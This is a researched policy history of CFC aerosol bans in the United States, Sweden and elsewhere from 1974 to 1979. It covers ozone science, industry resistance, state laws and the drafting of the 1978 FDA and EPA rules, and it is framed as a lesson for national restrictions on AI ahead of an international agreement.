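# National bans on CFC aerosol sprays before the Montreal Protocol, and what they suggest for AI agreements

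## What CFCs were used for and why they threatened the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They cooled refrigerators from the 1930s and, later, cars. Manufacturers also used them to blow bubbles into plastic foam, clean electronic parts and propel hairspray from cans. In 1974 two chemists argued that these gases would slowly thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Over the next seven years a few governments, including the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway, banned CFCs from most spray cans, though no treaty required them to. The first treaty with binding limits, the Montreal Protocol, followed in 1987. This order of events bears on the open question of whether a country that unilaterally restricts artificial intelligence makes an international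 agreement more likely.

### The chemicals and their uses

CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂) made up most of the CFC trade. Chemists call them fully halogenated because chlorine or fluorine replaces all of methane's hydrogen atoms. Full halogenation is why the molecules last so long, and most of the early laws defined what they banned by it.

CFCs were first developed for use in refrigerators. Hoffmann and Klauder explain in *Fluorocarbons*, the US Food and Drug Administration's environmental impact statement of February 1978, that among the gases CFCs replaced, ethylene was flammable, sulphur dioxide was toxic and corrosive, and ammonia was all three. According to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, Thomas Midgley, Albert Henne and Robert McNary identified CFCs as refrigerants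 in 1928 while working for General Motors and its refrigerator division. CFCs were nonflammable, noncorrosive, odourless and very low in toxicity. General Motors patented this family of chemicals and perfected their manufacture with the chemical company DuPont. They were also fairly cheap to make.

After the Second World War, researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found that insecticide was far more effective when a pressurised refrigerant scattered it as a fine mist. Low-pressure valves followed in the 1950s, and a blend of CFC-11 and CFC-12 became the standard aerosol propellant, the gas that drives the product out of a spray can.

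In 1973, countries outside the Soviet bloc made 1.7 billion pounds (about 770,000 tonnes) of CFC-11 and CFC-12, 11% more than the year before. These figures come from *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), a report by the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, a group of US agencies that studied the question for five months. About an eighth of all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced up to then was made that year. The United States made and used about half of the world total.

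Bohm, in *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*, gives the division by use in 1974 for the United States and for the whole OECD, the club of industrial economies:

| Use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, 1974 | United States (%) | All OECD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| Refrigerants | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Plastics (mainly foams) | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Other, including solvents | 6.2 | 3.9 |

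The percentages in the American column add up to slightly more than 100. If the United States accounted for about half of OECD use, the other members must have put around 70% of their CFCs into spray cans. The federal task force gave lower American shares, about half for aerosols and 28% for refrigerants, but it counted all fluorocarbons, not just CFCs. These included a refrigerant, now known as HCFC-22, that does not work as a propellant.

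### The Molina–Rowland hypothesis

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their argument in June 1974. A few years earlier, other scientists had warned that nitrogen oxides from supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. James Lovelock, a British scientist, had built an instrument that could detect traces of CFCs in air, and he found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. His finding led Molina and Rowland to ask where the gas would eventually go.

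Almost nothing removes CFCs from the lower atmosphere. Rain does not wash them out, because they barely dissolve in water. The hydroxyl radical, a reactive fragment of water, breaks down most industrial gases that contain hydrogen by stripping away hydrogen atoms, but CFCs have none. Sunlight does not break them down there either, because oxygen and ozone higher up absorb the ultraviolet wavelengths that could.

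So the molecules drift upward. CFCs are heavier than air, which might seem to rule this out, but Rowland (1991), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, points out that large movements of air carry trace gases up regardless of their weight. Above about 20 km there is less and less ozone overhead to shield them, and short-wave ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom:

CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

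The fragment left behind soon gives up a second chlorine atom. Each free atom then enters a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes free again. Add the two lines together and the chlorine cancels out:

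O₃ + O → 2 O₂

Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, which speeds up the destruction of ozone without being used up. Each cycle removes one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom, which would otherwise have joined an O₂ molecule to make new ozone.

The cycle sometimes stops when chlorine forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, but sunlight or hydroxyl usually frees the chlorine again. The cycle ends permanently only when the chlorine sinks back to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. In 1975 the federal task force expected one chlorine atom to react with "thousands" of oxygen atoms or ozone molecules before that happened. Rowland later put the average at about 100,000 ozone molecules. The fluorine in CFCs does little harm by comparison because it quickly forms hydrogen fluoride, which is inert.

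At first the evidence came only from calculations, and nobody had measured a loss of ozone that they could attribute to CFCs. Several groups had independently calculated the expected loss, and their answers agreed to within about a factor of two. This agreement was only partly reassuring, because groups can share the same simplifications. The European Commission, in *Fluorocarbons in the environment* (1977), listed the main criticisms of the time, including that a one-dimensional model could not represent how air moves. It also reported the US National Academy of Sciences' 1976 estimate that emissions held at the 1973 level would eventually remove about 7% of the ozone, with a range from 2% to 20%.

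### Delay, health and the public-good problem

Rowland gives average atmospheric lifetimes of 75 years for CFC-11 and 110 years for CFC-12. At that rate, about two-fifths of the CFC-12 released in 1974 will still be in the air in 2074. The gas also takes years to reach the stratosphere, where it damages ozone, so the harm comes well after the emission. In 1975 the federal task force estimated that ozone loss so far was between 0.5% and 1%, possibly 2%. It expected that even if all releases stopped immediately, ozone would keep falling for about a decade, to an eventual loss of 1.3% to 3%, and then could take a century or more to recover.

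Waiting for proof was a poor option. Ozone varies so much by day, season and latitude that the task force thought only an average fall of 5% to 10%, lasting several years, could be blamed on human activity with any confidence. The National Academy expected a loss of only 3.5% after some fifty years of steady emissions. On those numbers a trustworthy signal might not have appeared before the 2020s, by which time decades of further loss would have been unavoidable. (Emissions were growing, which would have brought the date forward, and in 1985 an ozone hole that the models had not predicted turned up over Antarctica.)

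Thinner ozone lets through more UV-B, the band of ultraviolet that causes sunburn. The best evidence of harm concerned non-melanoma skin cancer, which is common and seldom fatal. Its incidence in the United States doubled with every 8 to 11 degrees of latitude towards the equator, and ultraviolet light reliably caused skin cancers in laboratory animals. The task force used the latitude pattern to estimate that each 1% of ozone lost would add between 2,100 and 15,000 American cases a year, with a median of 6,000, to an existing total of about 300,000. At the median estimate, a 7% loss would add about 42,000 cases a year, a rise of 14%. The evidence for a link to melanoma, which kills far more of those who get it, was weaker. Andersen and colleagues also list cataracts, a weakened immune system and damage to crops among the harms.

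The damage affected every country, wherever the gas came from, because CFCs last long enough for winds to spread them around the globe. A can of deodorant sprayed in Ohio does as much harm to the ozone over Norway as one sprayed in Oslo. Economists call an intact ozone layer a global public good, because nobody can shut a country out of the benefit and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others. Countries tend to provide too little of such goods, because a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with countries that do nothing.

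The United States was unusually well placed to act alone. It accounted for about half of world CFC use, and some 60% of that was in spray cans, so a national ban on CFC sprays could in principle cut world use by around 30%. The other 70% would remain, and the task force expected demand to grow faster abroad, where markets were further from saturation. It therefore urged international cooperation.

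### The industry, and why spray cans came first

Six companies made fluorocarbons in the United States, and at least 48 more made them in over 23 other countries. DuPont, the largest producer, sold CFCs under the name Freon and had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). CFCs were a bulk commodity, and DuPont's scale gave it an advantage over its rivals. Shipping CFCs cost a lot relative to their price, so producers built their plants close to large markets.

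Estimates of how many American jobs depended on CFCs varied widely. Producers told the task force that more than 1 million jobs had some connection with fluorocarbons, only 4,000 of them in making the chemicals. A DuPont spokesman put the figure at 200,000 in the same year, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. The estimates probably differ because jobs were counted to different points along the supply chain. A refrigerator salesman's job depended on CFCs in some sense, but a ban on CFC hairspray would hardly affect it.

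Spray cans were the obvious place to begin, partly because they release their propellant as soon as they are used. Refrigerators hold their coolant for years and lose it through leaks, servicing or scrapping. Cutting CFC aerosols therefore reduced emissions at once, while emissions from existing refrigerators could be reduced later through better seals or recycling.

More than 90% of the fluorocarbon in American aerosols went into personal products, mostly hairspray, deodorant and antiperspirant. Hoffmann and Klauder wrote of the "negligible benefit" of uses that served mainly as conveniences. It would be harder to say that about refrigerating food.

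Most importantly, alternatives were already on sale. Fluorocarbons propelled only 50% to 60% of aerosol cans sold in the US, and most household sprays used other propellants. Hydrocarbon gases worked for many products, though they are flammable. Deodorant had long come in sticks and roll-ons, and hairspray came in pump bottles. The federal task force conceded that no known alternative propellant suited some products that needed a very fine, controlled spray, but it thought that packaging without propellant could replace many aerosols and might cost consumers less. Andersen and colleagues report that substitutes for cosmetic sprays were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry later switched voluntarily, with government support.

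CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration than in aerosol sprays. Industry representatives knew of no suitable replacement for most uses of CFC-11 and CFC-12 as coolants. HCFC-22 would have required costly redesign, and ammonia would have brought back the dangers of earlier refrigerants. American regulators also had existing powers over most consumer sprays, but none over car air conditioning or foam-blowing. An aerosol ban was therefore cheap, quick and possible under existing law, but it did not limit growth in the uses where CFCs were hardest to replace.

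### Main events, 1974–1990

The national aerosol bans came before the ozone hole of 1985, though later accounts sometimes reverse the order. Hoffmann and Klauder were already describing the American and Swedish measures in February 1978, but *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, presents the bans as a response to the hole.

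- **June 1974:** Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis.
- **1975:** Oregon bans CFC aerosols. In June the federal task force calls fluorocarbon releases "a legitimate cause for concern".
- **September–October 1976:** The National Academy of Sciences finds that cuts will probably be necessary but that a two-year delay would do little harm. Within a month, as Resources, in *Aerosol Sprays*, reported, federal agencies begin to announce a phase-out regardless.
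- **March 1977:** Experts meet in Washington at the request of the United Nations Environment Programme, whose proceedings appeared as UNEP's *Ozone Layer* (1979). UNEP adopts a World Plan of Action the same year.
- **1978:** Sweden enacts a ban on CFC propellants in January, effective from mid-1979. The United States bans their nonessential uses.
- **1980:** The US Environmental Protection Agency proposes to extend controls beyond aerosols.
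- **1981:** UNEP decides to draft a global convention.
- **March 1985:** Governments agree on the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits on CFCs.
- **May 1985:** British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole.
- **September 1986:** DuPont announces that it will support international limits.
- **September 1987:** Twenty-four countries and the European Commission sign the Montreal Protocol.
- **1990:** The parties tighten the protocol in London and create a fund to help developing countries comply.

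## Boycotts, company withdrawals and state bans in the United States, 1974–1977

Five months after Molina and Rowland published, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental law group, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban spray cans that used CFC propellants. The commission had 120 days to answer such a petition, and by law it had to ban any product that posed an "unreasonable risk of injury". According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), the NRDC cited Michael McElroy of Harvard, who calculated that use at current rates would destroy 10% of the ozone layer within fifteen years. Two years later, the National Academy of Sciences estimated a much smaller loss of 3.5% after fifty years.

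The commission put off its answer until the federal task force had reported, and the NRDC sued to force a decision. In August 1975, according to Hoffmann and Klauder, the commission refused the petition because it could not tell whether the ozone hypothesis was correct. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a second NRDC petition, saying that the Academy had not finished its study.

### Shoppers and companies

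Shoppers began what was in effect a loose consumer boycott before either agency acted. In February 1975 a character in the television comedy *All in the Family* picked up his wife's hairspray and called it a killer, in front of some 43 million viewers. Sales of aerosols of all kinds had already fallen by 5% to 10% in 1974, from 3 billion cans the year before, according to industry figures in the report of the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere. Concern about ozone cannot explain all of that drop, since Molina and Rowland did not publish until June 1974. World CFC use was still growing that year, but it fell in 1975 and again in 1976, and *Resources* attributed the decline to "adverse publicity".

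Shoppers who gave up aerosol sprays altogether also hurt the makers of the many sprays that contained no CFCs. The task force advised regulators to start work at once on labels for CFC aerosols, partly to protect companies that used other gases.

On 17 June 1975 SC Johnson, then trading as Johnson Wax, announced that it had removed CFC propellants from all its production lines. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* ranks it as the fifth-largest American maker of aerosols at the time. The company took out full-page newspaper advertisements and promised labels telling customers to "use with confidence" because the can contained no fluorocarbons "claimed to harm the ozone layer". According to SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, the decision forced the company out of the aerosol business in several countries where it had no alternative ready, and out of the British antiperspirant market,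 which it led. Another chief executive reportedly shouted at Sam Johnson, who ran the company, that he was going to "ruin" the industry.

This is SC Johnson's own flattering account, but it includes a commercial motive. Propane and isobutane worked well as substitutes and were among the cheapest gases available, and the company says it eventually saved millions of dollars. It also mainly sold household products, which were easier to convert than hairspray. It was not quite the first company to move. A DuPont scientist had told Nevada legislators in April that Shaklee, a consumer-products company, had already given up aerosol cans because of health hazards. Other companies followed over the next three years. By the time the federal phase-out began in October 1978, many producers had already switched to other propellants or to pumps, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases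 in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

### DuPont's case for waiting

DuPont had the most to lose. In 1974 its vice-president Raymond McCarthy told Congress that the ozone hypothesis was "purely speculative" (Multinational Monitor, 1990), and in 1975 the company bought its own full-page advertisements. The DuPont spokesman who said the industry provided 200,000 jobs also valued it at $8 billion and warned of massive disruption if the government curtailed it.

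Industry representatives told the task force that refrigeration and air conditioning accounted for about $5.5 billion of national output and CFC aerosols for another $2 billion. If DuPont's $8 billion figure included the same things, nearly three-quarters of the output the company described as at risk came from cooling, which the NRDC's petition on spray cans did not address.

DuPont also made a promise in a *New York Times* advertisement of 30 June 1975: if reputable evidence showed a health hazard from ozone depletion, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The wording comes from *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, which also quotes DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" two weeks later. But the promise is not in doubt, because a DuPont scientist had already made it in Nevada two months before the advertisement.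 DuPont never specified what would count as reputable evidence or who would judge it. The Academy broadly confirmed the hypothesis in 1976, yet two years later the EPA still listed DuPont among the country's CFC producers, and the company did not support international limits until 1986.

DuPont wanted two to three years for research. Nineteen CFC producers worldwide had agreed to spend between $3.75 million and $5 million over three years on measuring chlorine in the stratosphere, modelling the atmosphere and timing the key reactions. Federal atmospheric research on the question cost about $14 million in fiscal year 1975 alone.

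### What the states did

At least 29 states considered a ban on CFC aerosols, a warning label or just a request for federal action. Hoffmann and Klauder found that only two, Oregon and Minnesota, had banned sales by early 1978.

Oregon passed its law in 1975. *Prohibition on sale or promotion; exemption for medical use*, the text that survives in the Oregon Revised Statutes (2021), bars anyone from selling an aerosol spray in the state after 1 March 1977, offering one for sale or giving one away as a sales inducement, if its propellant is CFC-11, CFC-12 or "any other saturated chlorofluorocarbon compound not containing hydrogen". (A saturated compound has only single bonds between its carbon atoms.) The final phrase stopped manufacturers from switching to another CFC of this kind. Oregonians could still use cans that they already owned or had bought in another state. The law exempted sprays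 for asthma and other respiratory disorders. Other medical sprays were exempt only if the State Board of Pharmacy ruled them essential to the treatment.

Oregon's legislators gave their reasons in the statute. In the version in FindLaw's *Oregon Revised Statutes Public Health and Safety § 468A.650*, they assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals was growing by 10% a year, which would destroy 13% of the ozone layer by 2014. That growth rate was out of date almost as soon as they adopted it, because American use fell sharply that year. They also cited evidence that inhaling aerosol sprays was dangerous.

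Minnesota passed a slower, more detailed law two years later. Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 373* (1977) allowed sales until 1 July 1979 but required wholesalers to put a warning on the front of every CFC can from 31 October 1977. It expressly excluded refrigeration and exempted the cleaning and repair of electronic equipment. It also listed exempt medical products, including inhalers and contraceptive foams, and broadly exempted other medical uses under professional supervision, whereas Oregon had left most decisions about medical uses to a board. A violation was a misdemeanour.

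The New York State Senate's *Distribution and sale of products containing chlorofluorocarbon compounds* required the state's environment commissioner to be ready to limit or prohibit sales of CFC sprays from January 1978, but only if he found that they would create a significant hazard. The federal task force took a similar approach.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 556, which would have prohibited aerosol containers from 1980, is an example of how such bills failed. The *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record many opponents at a hearing on 30 April 1975. The manager of Capitol Packaging, which employed about 35 people in the town of Sparks, said the bill would put the plant out of business. Hauliers feared it would harm the state's growing warehouse trade. An air-conditioning contractor objected because his industry used the same kind of gas, although the bill was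 about spray cans. The sponsor was already offering to soften the bill so that warehouses could still supply other states.

DuPont sent Clark Coffman from its Freon division. He argued that a law passed on theory alone might have to be repealed, that research would settle the matter by the end of 1977, and that federal action would matter more because Nevada released only one-sixteenth of 1% of the world's CFCs. The last point was true of every state to some degree, which is the public-good problem on a smaller scale. Nevada never enacted the ban.

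### One federal rule or fifty

Coffman's remark is weak evidence that industry preferred national regulation to a patchwork of state laws. In April 1975 there was no federal rule, and DuPont was asking for delay in Washington as well, so it could favor federal action without accepting any immediate restrictions.

Better evidence comes from Minnesota two years later. By then the FDA had ordered a warning with the same wording as Minnesota's, but it let manufacturers put the warning on any panel where shoppers were likely to read it, while Minnesota required it on the front. The cosmetics industry's trade association, together with Fabergé, Revlon and Estée Lauder, asked a federal court to block the state's label rule, and the court did so on the day the rule was due to take effect. The judge, Devitt (1977), concluded in *Cosmetic, Toiletry & Frag. Ass'n, Inc. v. State of Minn.* that the federal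 rule probably pre-empted, or displaced, Minnesota's. Special packaging for one state would be expensive, and he expected a more prominent label to prevent only a minuscule amount of ozone loss in the eighteen months before the bans. The United States Court of Appeals, Eighth Circuit, upheld his order the following May in *Cosmetic Toiletry and Fragrance Association Inc v. State of Minnesota* (1978).

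The companies challenged only Minnesota's label requirement, not its ban. Devitt noted that the FDA had no national ban in force and allowed states to adopt their own. He also observed that a manufacturer could fairly easily stop selling a product in one state, and that this was probably cheaper than relabelling it. This weakens the idea that state bans drove industry to ask for a federal one, but the case does show companies using an existing federal rule to get rid of a stricter state rule.

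It is unclear whether Oregon or Minnesota ever prosecuted anyone under its ban. Some Oregon retailers evidently took the law seriously, since they complained in 1977 that unsellable stock would cost them thousands of dollars, according to Bend Source, an Oregon newspaper. Minnesota's ban added little, because by the time it took effect in July 1979, federal rules had already stopped manufacture and interstate shipment for most uses, and only old stock was still on the shelves.

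### The task force and the Academy

The task force reported in June 1975. Unless new evidence removed the concern, it wanted to limit CFC-11 and CFC-12 to topping up existing cooling equipment, closed systems that recycled the gas, and other uses that released none. That would have ruled out most CFC foams as well as sprays. The task force recommended that, if the Academy agreed with its assessment, agencies begin writing rules that could take effect by January 1978.

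This gave DuPont roughly the time it had asked for, since Coffman had promised answers by the end of 1977. But DuPont and the task force disagreed about what to do if the research proved inconclusive. DuPont wanted no restrictions until someone proved harm, while the task force wanted restrictions to go ahead unless someone found a serious flaw in the theory. *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response* (Schulz, 1975) reported that industry accused the task force of "pre-judging" the question.

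Schulz, a lawyer, had the opposite complaint. The task force had argued that when harm appears decades after exposure, officials should treat a well-founded prediction as if the damage were happening now. He therefore questioned why it would wait for the Academy, whose study was another review of existing research, and suspected a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and those that did not. His own account of the courts suggests a better reason for waiting. Judges had recently overturned limits on lead in petrol because the Environmental Protection Agency could not point to harm that had already occurred. Although they later withdrew that decision, an agency planning to ban a product over invisible damage to the stratosphere had good reason to want the Academy's support.

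The Academy's committee published *Halocarbons, Environmental Effects of Chlorofluoromethane Release* (National Research Council, 1976) in September 1976. The committee accepted that CFCs deplete ozone and concluded that selective regulation was "almost certain to be necessary at some time". But it advised waiting for up to two years, because measurements already under way would narrow the uncertainty considerably. It said regulators should then act if an eventual ozone loss of more than a few per cent was still a serious possibility.

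The committee based its advice on a comparison between governments halving CFC releases in 1977 and doing so in 1979. It estimated that the two-year delay would change ozone depletion at any later date by no more than one-sixth of 1%, and might cause fewer than five extra deaths a year after more than a century. On the task force's median estimate, a lasting loss of that size would cause about 1,000 more cases of non-melanoma skin cancer a year in the United States, very few of them fatal.

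Federal agencies accepted the committee's science but rejected its advice to wait two years, which they could do without disputing its numbers. The committee had weighed the small harm from waiting against the value of better information, while the agencies weighed the risk against the value of hairspray, which they thought negligible. The disagreement mattered less than it seemed to, because the delay the Academy had recommended happened anyway. The agencies announced their plans in October 1976, and the first stage of the federal ban took effect two years later.

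### How far use had fallen before the federal ban

Much of the reduction had already happened by then. The EPA reported that CFC releases from aerosols fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. State law can explain almost none of this drop. Only Oregon had a ban in force, and because the state had about 1% of the country's population, its ban would have accounted for only about 3 million pounds a year.

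It is harder to say how much of the decline was due to worry about ozone. Resources reported that world CFC use fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975 and that the whole drop took place in the United States. With world output at 1.7 billion pounds or more, that is a drop of at least 250 million pounds in one year, which is more than the fall in aerosol use over four years. Unless one of the figures is wrong, other uses must have shrunk too, and the recession of 1974–75 is a likely cause. The recession probably cut spending on sprays as well. Manufacturers also had a financial reason to switch, because other propellants were cheaper.

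The federal ban therefore accounts for at most the last three-fifths of the fall from the 1973 level, and perhaps less, because some of the remaining producers might have switched without it. However, companies knew from October 1976 that a ban was coming, so part of the decline in 1977 may have been an early effect of the ban. The ban also made the change hard to reverse. A company that dropped CFCs because of bad publicity could have gone back to them once customers lost interest, especially in hairsprays and deodorants, where a fine, nonflammable spray was worth paying for.

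## How the 1978 US federal ban was written

On 17 March 1978, two federal agencies published the rules that banned most CFC sprays in the United States. The FDA's rule covered cosmetics, medicines, medical devices and food, and the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) rule covered most other sprays. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) added a notice explaining why it would not issue its own ban. All three documents are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)*, which also contains papers from the treaty talks of the 1980s.

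The rules banned one use of CFCs but left the chemicals legal. A factory could still make CFC-12 for refrigerators, so much of the drafting dealt with how the agencies would tell that gas from the CFC-12 in a can of deodorant.

### Why three agencies acted

US law assigned different kinds of product to different regulators, so a hairspray and a furniture polish came under different statutes even if both cans held the same gas.

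| Agency | Statute | Main products | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Deodorants, hairsprays, fragrances, medicines, medical devices, food | Ban |
| EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act | Industrial and household sprays, pesticides | Ban |
| CPSC | Consumer Product Safety Act | Household cleaners, air fresheners | Warning label; left the ban to the EPA |

When the agencies announced their proposals in 1977, CPSC estimated that the FDA regulated about 85% of all products with CFC propellants. The FDA had no ozone law to apply, so it used its ordinary powers over unsafe goods. Its rule declared any product with a CFC propellant "adulterated and/or misbranded", terms that usually describe contaminated food or false labels.

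The EPA relied on the new Toxic Substances Control Act, which allowed it to restrict a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The CPSC had reached a preliminary view that CFC sprays should be banned under its own act, but it stood aside because the EPA's powers covered the same household products.

The new act excluded foods, drugs, cosmetics, medical devices and pesticides. The EPA had first proposed to stop companies making CFCs for almost any spray. Several companies and trade groups objected that the agency had no authority over gas intended for cosmetics, and the EPA largely agreed. But it pointed out that no physical test could show what a batch of CFC-12 was for. It therefore presumed that the act covered all CFCs unless the manufacturer could clearly show otherwise. Any producer that still made CFCs for permitted sprays had to get a signed statement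 from every customer, including refrigeration customers, saying whether the gas was for a spray. Producers and companies that filled spray cans also had to send the EPA annual reports for three years.

The act excluded pesticides, but the EPA reasoned that a CFC became part of a pesticide only when someone mixed it with the insecticide, so the agency could still use the act to ban the mixing.

### Requests for delay

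Of the general comments the FDA received, 27 supported the ban and 7 opposed it. The American Chemical Society, a professional body, objected that this was the first regulation to rest on an "unverified scientific projection" and called it a dangerous precedent. Other critics asked for delays of six months to three years. The FDA answered that the law did not require it to wait until someone had been hurt.

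In 1977 NASA estimated that CFC releases at the 1975 rate would eventually destroy between 10.8% and 16.5% of the ozone layer, roughly double the 7% that the National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1976. Industry argued that there was time for more research because sales of CFC propellants had already fallen by 40%. The FDA replied that the higher forecast more than cancelled out the benefit of lower sales. It added that world production had hardly fallen, and it linked a worldwide reduction to strong domestic action by the United States.

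The forecast had doubled in a year and might well change again. Much of the increase came from a new measurement of the speed of a single reaction, and the Academy urged "reasonable caution" about the models in December 1977. The FDA conceded that further research might show no ozone depletion at all. It went ahead partly because nobody could say when the remaining questions would be settled, and it promised to suspend or withdraw the rule if new findings justified it.

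One person suggested a tax on CFC sprays instead. The FDA doubted that a tax would reduce sales enough, and Congress would have had to pass it. The agency also thought it wrong to let people who could afford the tax decide how much risk everyone else had to bear.

### What counted as a CFC propellant

Both agencies banned "fully halogenated chlorofluoroalkanes", in effect the same hydrogen-free CFCs that Oregon had banned. As in Oregon, a company could not comply by changing from one CFC to another.

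The definition did not cover HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b, which contain hydrogen and mostly break down lower in the atmosphere. Producers hoped to develop both as propellants, but both had caused mutations in bacteria. The producers DuPont and Allied Chemical advised against using them in consumer sprays until further tests showed they were safe. Industry asked the FDA to postpone the ban until December 1980 so that companies could finish the tests. The FDA refused because pumps and other propellant-free packaging were already available.

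The second definition caused more trouble. The FDA defined a propellant as a liquefied or compressed gas that expels "a liquid or solid material different from the propellant", so a CFC that served only as a solvent or as the active ingredient was still legal. The EPA gave the example of a can in which CFC-12 pushes out CFC-113, a cleaning solvent. The ban applied only to the CFC-12, so if the manufacturer replaced it with carbon dioxide, the can could still spray CFC-113 into the air.

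Sprays that chill the skin to relieve muscle pain show how a company could have exploited this distinction. When manufacturers asked the FDA about several of them, it decided that its rule did not apply to three that contained only CFCs, because the CFCs were the product and were not expelling anything else. The FDA banned another spray, which contained two CFCs along with menthol, camphor and other ingredients, because the CFCs pushed the other ingredients out of the can. The company could have removed those ingredients, filled the can entirely with CFCs and sold it legally, even though each can would then have released more CFC than the banned version. It is unclear whether any company did this.

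The FDA did foresee some loopholes. It refused to exempt a propellant just because it had a second use, since many propellants also act as solvents and too many products could have claimed the exemption. It also widened the definition in the final rule to cover a propellant in "a separate container", after learning of an anaesthetic sprayer that kept the CFC in one container and the drug in another. However, it let food companies use CFCs to put air into foamed or sprayed foods.

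The CPSC's labelling rule was broader than the EPA's ban because it also covered household sprays that released only CFCs or that the EPA considered essential. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the label had to warn that the product contained a CFC that might harm health and the environment by reducing ozone in the upper atmosphere. A household chiller made of pure CFC could therefore stay on sale, but it had to carry the warning.

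### Essential uses

The FDA exempted five kinds of medical product. All but the last delivered a measured dose:

- steroid sprays for the nose
- steroid inhalers
- inhalers containing drugs that open the airways, mainly for asthma
- inhalers containing ergotamine, a migraine drug
- contraceptive vaginal foams

The EPA's list was more varied:

- devices that warn miners of danger by releasing a foul smell
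- sprays that stop plastic and rubber products sticking to their moulds
- some sprays against flying insects, for use in aircraft and in commercial premises that handle food
- diamond-grit spray
- cleaners, lubricants and coatings for electrical and electronic equipment, except in consumer products
- products needed to maintain and operate aircraft safely
- military uses that the EPA and the Secretary of Defense agreed were essential

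Anyone could ask the FDA to add a product to its list, but the petitioner had to show three things:

1. There was no technically feasible alternative to using a CFC in the product.
2. The product provided a substantial benefit to health, the environment or the public that people could not get without the CFC.
3. The product did not release a significant amount of CFC, or the consequences of banning it justified the release.

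The FDA applied this test strictly. The migraine inhaler was not on the list it proposed in 1977, but the FDA added it after supporters supplied evidence that the spray worked as fast as an injection and helped patients who were too sick to keep a tablet down. The FDA also removed a spray that preserved cell samples for cancer tests, after finding that laboratories could use a pump or a dropper instead.

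The manufacturer of a dry shampoo for hospital patients argued that losing it would damage their morale. The FDA replied that a hand pump could deliver the same starch. It also turned down a measured-dose spray of lidocaine, an anaesthetic for the mouth. The company had explained why other propellants and an ointment would not work, but not why a dentist could not use an injection or a cotton swab.

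The EPA was more lenient with electrical and aviation products. It admitted that it did not have enough information to tell which sprays were essential, so it exempted nearly all of them. At the FDA, by contrast, a company lost its exemption if it could not prove its case. The EPA planned to review its exemptions in a second phase, when it would regulate other uses of CFCs, but it later abandoned that phase.

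### How the exemptions shrank

The next major cut to the exemptions came 15 years later, when the EPA (1993) used new powers in the Clean Air Act to extend the controls to a wider range of nonessential products. The EPA acknowledged that the 1978 ban had never covered some pressurised dispensers containing CFCs.

Congress used a simpler test for HCFCs, the group that includes HCFC-22. The EPA explained that, from January 1994, the law itself prohibited the sale of "any aerosol product or other pressurized dispenser" containing an HCFC, with some exceptions. It no longer mattered whether the gas was a propellant, a solvent or the product itself.

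The exemption for inhalers lasted even longer. FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Essential Use Determinations* (1999) proposed a new standard for deciding which medical products still needed CFCs, and FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Essential-Use Determinations* (2002) adopted the final version. In April 2005, 27 years after the original ban, FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005) removed albuterol inhalers, a common asthma treatment, from the agency's list of essential uses.

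Part of the reason was probably that changing the gas in an inhaler changes an approved medicine, so a company needs the FDA's permission to sell the new version. The 1978 rule also made delay easy. The FDA required detailed evidence from anyone who wanted a new exemption, but it set no expiry date for exemptions already on the list.

### The timetable, old stock and exports

The agencies kept to the three dates that they had proposed in 1977:

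- **15 October 1978:** Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for banned sprays.
- **15 December 1978:** Other companies had to stop filling cans with them.
- **15 April 1979:** Companies could no longer send newly released stock of FDA-regulated sprays across state lines.

Each group of companies thus had some time to use up what it had bought from the group before. The EPA dropped the April deadline for the products it regulated, because it expected finished cans to run out once nobody could make the gas or fill new cans. There was no recall, and shops could keep selling cans already on the shelf or in distribution until none were left, as the EPA told consumers when the phase-out began.

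Imports were a more serious problem. If the ban had applied only to American factories, companies could have filled the cans abroad and shipped them to the United States. Economists call it leakage when a restricted activity moves to a place the restriction does not cover. The EPA therefore banned imports of CFCs for nonessential sprays under its control, in bulk or in finished cans, from 15 December 1978.

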